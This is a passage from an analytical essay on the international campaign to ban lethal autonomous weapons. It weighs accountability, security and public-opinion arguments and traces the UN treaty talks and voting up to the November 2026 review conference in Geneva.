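Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) is the campaign's main statement of the argument about accountability. According to a summary by Harvard Law School, whose human rights clinic co-published the report, programmers, manufacturers and military personnel could all escape liability, which would leave victims without redress and remove a deterrent to future crimes.

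One objection is that armies already have command responsibility, which makes a commander liable for crimes by subordinates if he knew or should have known of them and failed to prevent or punish them. Horowitz suggests extending this rule to cover what robots do, which would give commanders a strong reason to use only weapons they trusted. He admits that it might be unfair to punish an officer for a malfunction that was not his fault.

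Heller agrees with Human Rights Watch that the existing doctrine would not fill the gap. If no human had a guilty state of mind, there was no crime for the commander to prevent. But he argues that the same gap exists today. A soldier who fires on an ambulance, honestly believing it is a tank, has committed no war crime, and neither has his commander. Horowitz recalls that when an American Patriot battery shot down allied aircraft in 2003, the army held nobody personally accountable. So campaigners would have to show that autonomous weapons widen the gap.

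Heller thinks that involving many people could even narrow the accountability gap. If a weapon mistook police uniforms for military ones, the officer who launched it might not have known about the fault, but a programmer who knew and kept quiet could face charges. An operator who kept using the weapon after such a mistake could hardly claim ignorance.

Campaigners fairly reply that a soldier's mistake is usually his own, while a software fault may be present in every copy of a weapon. Armies can also discipline a careless soldier without convicting him of a war crime, but it is harder to call someone careless for failing to understand a system that even its designers cannot explain.

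Still, this argument supports regulation more strongly than it supports a ban. In the United Nations report, Heyns proposed that armies assign responsibility before they use a weapon, install recording devices and review the footage after every lethal use. He also suggested relying more on state responsibility, which does not require a court to find one person guilty. Under those rules, investigators might know more about a robot's mistake than they now know about most soldiers' mistakes.

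### Security

1. Autonomous weapons react faster than people, and their software is cheap to copy.
2. Once one army relies on them, its rivals will feel they have to follow, and armed groups will get them too.
3. Wars will then start more easily and escalate before anyone can intervene.
4. States should therefore agree on limits before the weapons spread.

Campaigners and scholars often compare escalation to the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading helped to send American share prices down and back up within minutes. Horowitz accepts that weapons from different countries could interact in a similarly unpredictable way. Heyns worried more about the decision to go to war. A government that risks no soldiers faces less opposition at home, and a weapon that works without a radio link would suit targeted killing anywhere in the world.

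Heller says the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons is that they make war easier, though he adds that this objection applies to most weapons of the past century. Heyns's answer to this point was that reducing the danger to your own side is different from removing it altogether.

AI researchers' main argument for a ban was the risk of an arms race. In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. Thousands of researchers signed it, as did Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. The signatories called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. They predicted that these weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" because, unlike nuclear weapons, they need no rare materials and any major military could afford to mass-produce them.

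The most serious objection is that nobody could check compliance. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's 2012 directive, developed this objection in his book *Army of None* (2018). Inspectors can count missiles, but a software update could make a drone autonomous without changing how it looks. Governments that obeyed the treaty would be vulnerable to those that cheated. Even after an attack, there may be no proof that the weapon was autonomous. A writer in Communications of the ACM points out that an army could disguise its use of autonomy, whereas observers can readily establish the use of a blinding laser.

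Two members of ICRAC, Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, proposed a partial solution in 2013. Each weapon would keep a sealed record of who authorised each attack, and inspectors could open it if someone made an accusation. This might work between governments that want to prove their innocence, but it is hard to imagine Russia or the United States handing over such records during a war.

A ban on autonomous weapons that target people may be easier to keep than a ban on all autonomous weapons. Scharre thought it more feasible because armies have less need for machines that target individual soldiers than for machines that stop missiles or destroy tanks. Governments would therefore have less reason to cheat, even if cheating remained hard to detect.

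### Researchers, tech workers and companies

The Future of Life Institute and the computer scientist Stuart Russell took the argument to a wider public with *Slaughterbots*, a short film they showed at the UN in Geneva in November 2017. In it, palm-sized drones use facial recognition to find students and politicians and kill them with small explosive charges. Scharre objected that the film ignored the defences governments would build, and that a treaty would not stop terrorists from assembling such drones. Russell and his colleagues replied that a treaty could stop companies from mass-producing the drones, so most people who might want thousands of them would be unable to get them. In July 2018, the institute launched a pledge not to help develop, make, trade or use lethal autonomous weapons, and Google DeepMind was among the companies that signed it.

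Google's staff forced the company to change its policy. Under Project Maven, Google was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage with AI. The project was not an autonomous weapon, but more than 3,000 employees signed a letter in April 2018 saying that Google should not be in the business of war, and some resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to design AI for weapons.

OpenAI dropped its general prohibition on military use in January 2024, and Google removed its pledge on weapons in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. Later in 2025, the Pentagon awarded both companies, along with Anthropic and xAI, contracts worth up to $200 million each. In its *80th session of the United Nations General Assembly, First Committee Statement* (2025), Stop Killer Robots called the new partnerships between defence and technology companies concerning.

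In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models. OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon and said the agreement kept humans responsible for the use of force. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, but that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence. His objection is a version of the legal argument, so it would no longer apply once the models became reliable enough.

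People who worry mainly about advanced AI agree with the campaign that machines should not decide whom to kill, and the Future of Life Institute supports a treaty. But the cases that worry them most are different. A single sentry gun behind a fence violates the campaign's principle of dignity but adds almost nothing to the risk of a global catastrophe. An AI system that advises a president on a nuclear launch could be far more dangerous, and the treaty would not cover it because a person still gives the order. Some also doubt that a ban is the best use of effort. In a 2022 report for the charity Founders Pledge, Christian Ruhl encouraged donors to look beyond a treaty to measures that rival great powers might accept.

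### Public opinion and the Martens clause

The campaign cites opinion polls partly because public feeling may have legal weight. Under the Martens clause, which dates from an 1899 peace conference at The Hague, people remain protected by the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience" in cases that treaties don't cover. *Heed the Call*, a 2018 study listed in Human Rights Watch's *Reviewing the Record* (2019), argued that fully autonomous weapons violate both.

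The main evidence of public conscience comes from polls by Ipsos. Respondents were told that the UN was reviewing weapons that, unlike today's drones, could select and attack targets without human intervention, and were asked how they felt about the use of such weapons in war. In January 2017, 56% of respondents across 23 countries were opposed and 24% in favour. In December 2018, 61% of nearly 19,000 respondents in 26 countries were opposed and 22% in favour. Two-thirds of the opponents said that machines should not be allowed to kill, and just over half said that the weapons would be unaccountable. A third poll, in 28 countries in late 2020, gave similar results. *Stopping Killer Robots*, a guide for policy makers from Stop Killer Robots, puts opposition in the later polls at more than three in five.

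The rise from 56% to 61% is weak evidence that people changed their minds, because the list of countries also changed. Ipsos used online panels and left out people over 64. In poorer countries, such panels overrepresent urban and more educated people.

Opposition also depends on what people hear first. Horowitz ran two survey experiments with Americans, published in *Research & Politics* in 2016. Respondents became significantly more willing to develop autonomous weapons when they read that other countries or armed groups were doing so, and much more willing to use them when this would protect American troops. The Ipsos question mentioned neither possibility, so it may measure a real first reaction, but a government that wanted such weapons would tell its public about both.

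Even a stable majority might not settle the legal question, because lawyers disagree about whether the Martens clause alone can outlaw a weapon. The International Court of Justice cited the clause in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons but did not find that the law prohibited them in every circumstance.

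## Thirteen years of talks at the United Nations

Since November 2013, governments have discussed autonomous weapons mainly in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The convention dates from 1980, and its bans and restrictions are in five protocols rather than in the main text. The protocols cover subjects such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and each binds only the states that accept it. Stop Killer Robots has asked for a sixth protocol, on autonomous weapons.

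The CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a proposal fails if even one of them objects. A government can therefore stop others from adopting a protocol that it could simply decline to join. Consensus also has an advantage, because China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States all belong to the CCW, and a protocol that none of them had blocked would carry weight with the armies most likely to use autonomous weapons. But the CCW last adopted a protocol in 2003, on unexploded munitions left behind by wars.

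### Deadlock in Geneva

CCW members held informal expert meetings every year from 2014 to 2016. They then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in November 2017. The group was open to every party and, despite its name, consisted mostly of diplomats. In 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed negotiating a binding instrument to ensure "meaningful human control", the campaign's phrase, but could not get consensus.

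In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles, including that humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them. Governments could accept the list without giving up any weapon, since it mostly restated duties they already had. By 2021 the options under discussion ranged from a treaty to a political declaration to no new measures, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and the group could not agree on any recommendations.

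The parties review the convention every five years, and campaigners hoped that the Sixth Review Conference, in December 2021, would open negotiations. Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* lists Austria and New Zealand among the states that wanted a total ban, with Russia and the United States opposed. The conference gave the expert group ten more days of meetings and told it to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". The group's July 2022 report contained no prohibitions or regulations. Stop Killer Robots' *Russia leads an assault on progress at UN discussions* declared that the CCW had failed. Human Rights Watch (2021) had already suggested negotiating elsewhere.

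### The turn to majority votes

Supporters of a treaty spent the next two years seeking allies in forums where no state had a veto. In October 2022 Austria delivered a joint statement at the General Assembly on behalf of 70 states, and the UN Human Rights Council commissioned a study of how new military technologies affect human rights. In February 2023 Costa Rica hosted a conference of Latin American and Caribbean governments, which issued the Belén Communiqué calling for a binding treaty. By that November, according to Reaching Critical Will, 36 states had signed the communiqué or a similar Ibero-American statement. Trinidad and Tobago, the Philippines and Sierra Leone hosted further regional meetings before Austria held a much larger conference in Vienna in April 2024.

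These conferences could not make law, but they drew in governments that had said little about the subject. They also gave a voice to the more than 60 UN members that do not belong to the CCW and so have no say in its decisions.

Austria also led a series of resolutions at the General Assembly, where the First Committee handles disarmament and decides by majority. The 2023 resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. The 2024 resolution set up consultations in New York in May 2025, and the 2025 resolution urged the CCW to finish its draft with a view to future negotiations. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* gives the number of supporting states for 2026.

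| First Committee vote | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| 2026 | 163 | – | – |

Russia and Belarus voted no in each of the first three years. India, Mali and Niger joined them in 2023, and North Korea did in 2024. The United States voted yes in 2023 and 2024 under President Biden, but voted no in 2025 under President Trump. Israel also voted no in 2025.

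The American switch was a smaller change than it looks, because the Biden administration had also opposed a treaty. It could vote for the earlier resolutions because they only asked for a report and some meetings. For the same reason, the 163 votes in 2026 do not mean that 163 governments want a treaty, and even the campaign claims only 130 do.

### The expert report of 2026

In November 2023 the CCW's member states gave its expert group three years to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The last phrase left open whether the instrument would be legally binding. The group met for ten days in both 2024 and 2025, working through successive drafts.

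Russia meanwhile used procedure to obstruct other CCW meetings. At the annual meeting in November 2024, it refused to confirm the rules of procedure unless the other parties restricted observers, who include campaigners. As a result, delegates held the whole meeting informally (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*).

During one week of talks in March 2026, the number of states willing to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft rose from over 40 to over 70, partly because a group of African states joined, according to WILPF. But the draft still needed consensus. On the last day of the final session, Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, reported doubts that states would agree on anything. States adopted a text that night, after Russia and the United States had insisted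 on the cuts to predictability, ethics and design. Human Rights Watch notes that the text also now refers only to humanitarian law rather than to all international law. That leaves out human rights law, which matters most when police or border guards use a weapon outside a war.

Campaigners and journalists then quoted several figures for the treaty's support, which measure different things:

- 130 states have at some time backed a legally binding instrument, by the campaign's count of August 2026.
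- 76 states had said by September 2026 that they were ready to move to negotiations, and 70 of these were CCW parties.
- 98 states supported a binding instrument at the mid-point of the November conference, again by the campaign's count. The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) also reported nearly 100.

Edwards (2026) reported in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that Nicole van Rooijen, the campaign's director, put the number of opponents at only about a dozen. Because the body works by consensus, one opponent would have been enough to block agreement.

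### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

When the Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. The conference's chair, Julien Thöni, proposed two years for a binding protocol. The United States wanted five years of talks towards a non-binding agreement, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026).

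France and Germany were in between. In October they had joined a call by 50 states for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), citing the *Guardian*. But during the conference France asked for a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany asked for an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol. A government can therefore be ready to negotiate without being ready for a binding treaty.

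On the opening day Russia blocked the agenda because it did not want the European Union, an observer, to speak. The delegates never formally adopted an agenda or rules of procedure and talked informally all week. Magnus Løvold of Lex International, a group that supports a treaty, tracked the changes to the proposed mandate, and the table draws on his account.

| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
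| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | "An instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
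| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

By two in the morning, the treaty's supporters had given up any promise that the result would be binding. Russia reportedly still objected to the word "negotiate" and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were removed. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that the supporters conceded because they feared leaving with nothing, as Stanciuc reported. Government experts will now work on the instrument and report back in 2028.

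The United States says that international law already governs these weapons and that guidelines would be more useful than new rules. Russia did not state a public position before the conference, and its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had not authorised him to accept negotiations of any kind. In earlier papers for the expert group, Russia had argued that existing humanitarian law was sufficient and that highly automated weapons could spare civilians by hitting military targets more accurately. The argument about accuracy is close to Arkin's case for autonomous weapons. It is a reason to permit accurate weapons, but it does not explain why governments should refuse to discuss banning uncontrollable ones.

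Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Turkey and the United States had also resisted binding rules. Because Russia objected to almost everything, none of these governments had to use its own veto, so it is hard to know how many would have blocked a treaty if Russia had given way.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement", though she acknowledged that people could see the glass as half full or half empty. The optimistic reading has some support, since the CCW's mandate has moved from "possible measures" in 2021 to "elements of an instrument" in 2023 and now to an instrument itself. But the 2021 mandate also used the words "elaborate, by consensus", and seven months later it had produced nothing. Any single party will be able to block the result in 2028 too.

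Stop Killer Robots called the decision a "watered-down mandate", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), and van Rooijen said the delay put civilians at risk. Since then the discussion has turned to leaving the CCW. Løvold wrote that states serious about the problem would have to pursue rules elsewhere. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, was more cautious, telling Deen (2026) in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* that a separate process would depend on whether the next two years of talks achieved anything and whether the pro-treaty states had the will to act.

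### Ways around the veto

Article 8 of the CCW contains a little-known procedure that might avoid the veto. Any party can propose a new protocol to the UN Secretary-General, who asks the other parties whether to hold a conference on it. If a majority agrees, the Secretary-General must convene one, and every state in the world may take part. Stop Killer Robots recommended this procedure in August 2026 as a fallback if the review conference failed.

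Calling a conference would take a majority of the 128 parties, or 65, and 70 had backed moving to negotiations by September. But those 70 had endorsed negotiations in general, and most of them probably expected the great powers to take part. If six of them were unwilling to override Russia and no others replaced them, supporters would lose their majority.

It is also unclear whether the conference could adopt a protocol by vote. Article 8 does not mention consensus, but any new protocol must be "adopted in the same manner as this Convention", and governments adopted the convention by consensus in 1980. Russia would surely argue that a new protocol therefore requires consensus too. Supporters could reply that the phrase refers to the formal steps of making a treaty, and that a conference open to all states can write its own rules of procedure. Rosert and Sauer think the convention allows majority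 decisions, but no CCW protocol has ever passed that way. The campaign's August briefing does not address the problem. Article 8 could probably get negotiations started, but a single state might still be able to veto the resulting protocol.

The General Assembly is a safer place to finish a treaty because all UN members can take part and none has a veto. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons. A few days later its supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3. The Assembly also launched the negotiations that produced the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, although no nuclear-armed state has joined it. Opponents can still attend negotiations and try to weaken the text, and a resolution to open them would attract fewer votes than Austria's resolutions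 have so far.

In a stand-alone process, the governments that want a treaty invite one another and set their own rules, as they did for landmines. Norway started such a process for cluster munitions after the CCW's review conference of November 2006 failed to agree on negotiations, and governments agreed on a treaty eighteen months later. A stand-alone process is probably the quickest route to a strong text, including a ban on weapons that target people. But it needs a government willing to host and pay for the negotiations, and the main producers of autonomous weapons would almost certainly stay away.

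A General Assembly process seems better for a treaty covering all autonomous weapons, because the treaty's detailed rules on testing and control would achieve little unless some states that have such weapons joined. A stand-alone treaty would make more sense for the ban on targeting people, which relies more on stigma. The campaign has not chosen between the two, and says in its briefing that starting negotiations matters more than the forum.

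### The voluntary alternative

Other governments have tried to set standards for military AI without a treaty. In February 2023 the Netherlands and South Korea held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague. The United States launched a political declaration there that commits its signatories to test military AI, train the people who use it and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. More than 50 states endorsed the declaration. About 60 endorsed a "blueprint for action" at the next summit, in Seoul in 2024.

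The campaign objects that these commitments are voluntary and do not prohibit any weapon, so a government can sign them, change nothing, and cite its signature as proof that it is acting. Supporters can answer that the texts cover decision-support systems, which the campaign's treaty would not, and that major military powers might accept them. The second argument became weaker at the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, when only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the declaration. China and the United States did not sign.

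The voluntary and treaty talks need not compete. The Stockholm research institute SIPRI (2025) warned that states might be missing a chance to connect their work on autonomous weapons with the wider discussion of military AI. But UN members could not agree on military AI either when they discussed it in Geneva in 2026. The Arms Control Association (2026) reported that the ideas ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill.

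### How much the campaign changed

In December 2019, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau instructed Canada's foreign minister to advance international efforts to ban fully autonomous weapons, as Mines Action Canada and others had urged for years. But Canada did not go on to lead a treaty process. In 2023, it joined the United States, Britain and others in proposing draft articles to the CCW that mostly restated existing prohibitions in humanitarian law.

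New Zealand has done more. In November 2021 its government adopted a policy of seeking a treaty to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others, which is what the campaign wants. The policy survived a change of government in 2023, and New Zealand was one of the seven states that proposed negotiating within a year. The campaign had an active national branch there, so it can reasonably claim some credit for the policy.

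The campaign's ideas have spread further than its pledges. In November 2026, Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called for bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those that nobody can adequately understand, predict or control. These bans nearly match the campaign's two prohibitions, but the Red Cross has recommended much the same since 2021, so Türk could have taken them from either. Governments have adopted only some of the campaign's language. The September text includes "control and human judgment" but omits the word "meaningful", which would have given people grounds to argue that a particular form of control was not enough.

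Governments and officials outside the campaign have taken most of the diplomatic steps since 2022. Austria drafted the resolutions and organised the Vienna conference. António Guterres, the Secretary-General, had been calling for a ban since 2018, and in October 2023 he and the president of the ICRC jointly asked governments to conclude a treaty by 2026. The ICRC also has more legal authority and more private access to armies than any campaign can have.

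The campaign contributed most at the beginning, when it put the subject on the agenda. Its later lobbying helps explain why so many small states without autonomous weapons joined the call for a treaty. Lobbying works best on governments that care what NGOs, voters and other diplomats think of them. In November 2026 the decisive objection came from Russia, where the campaign had very little leverage.
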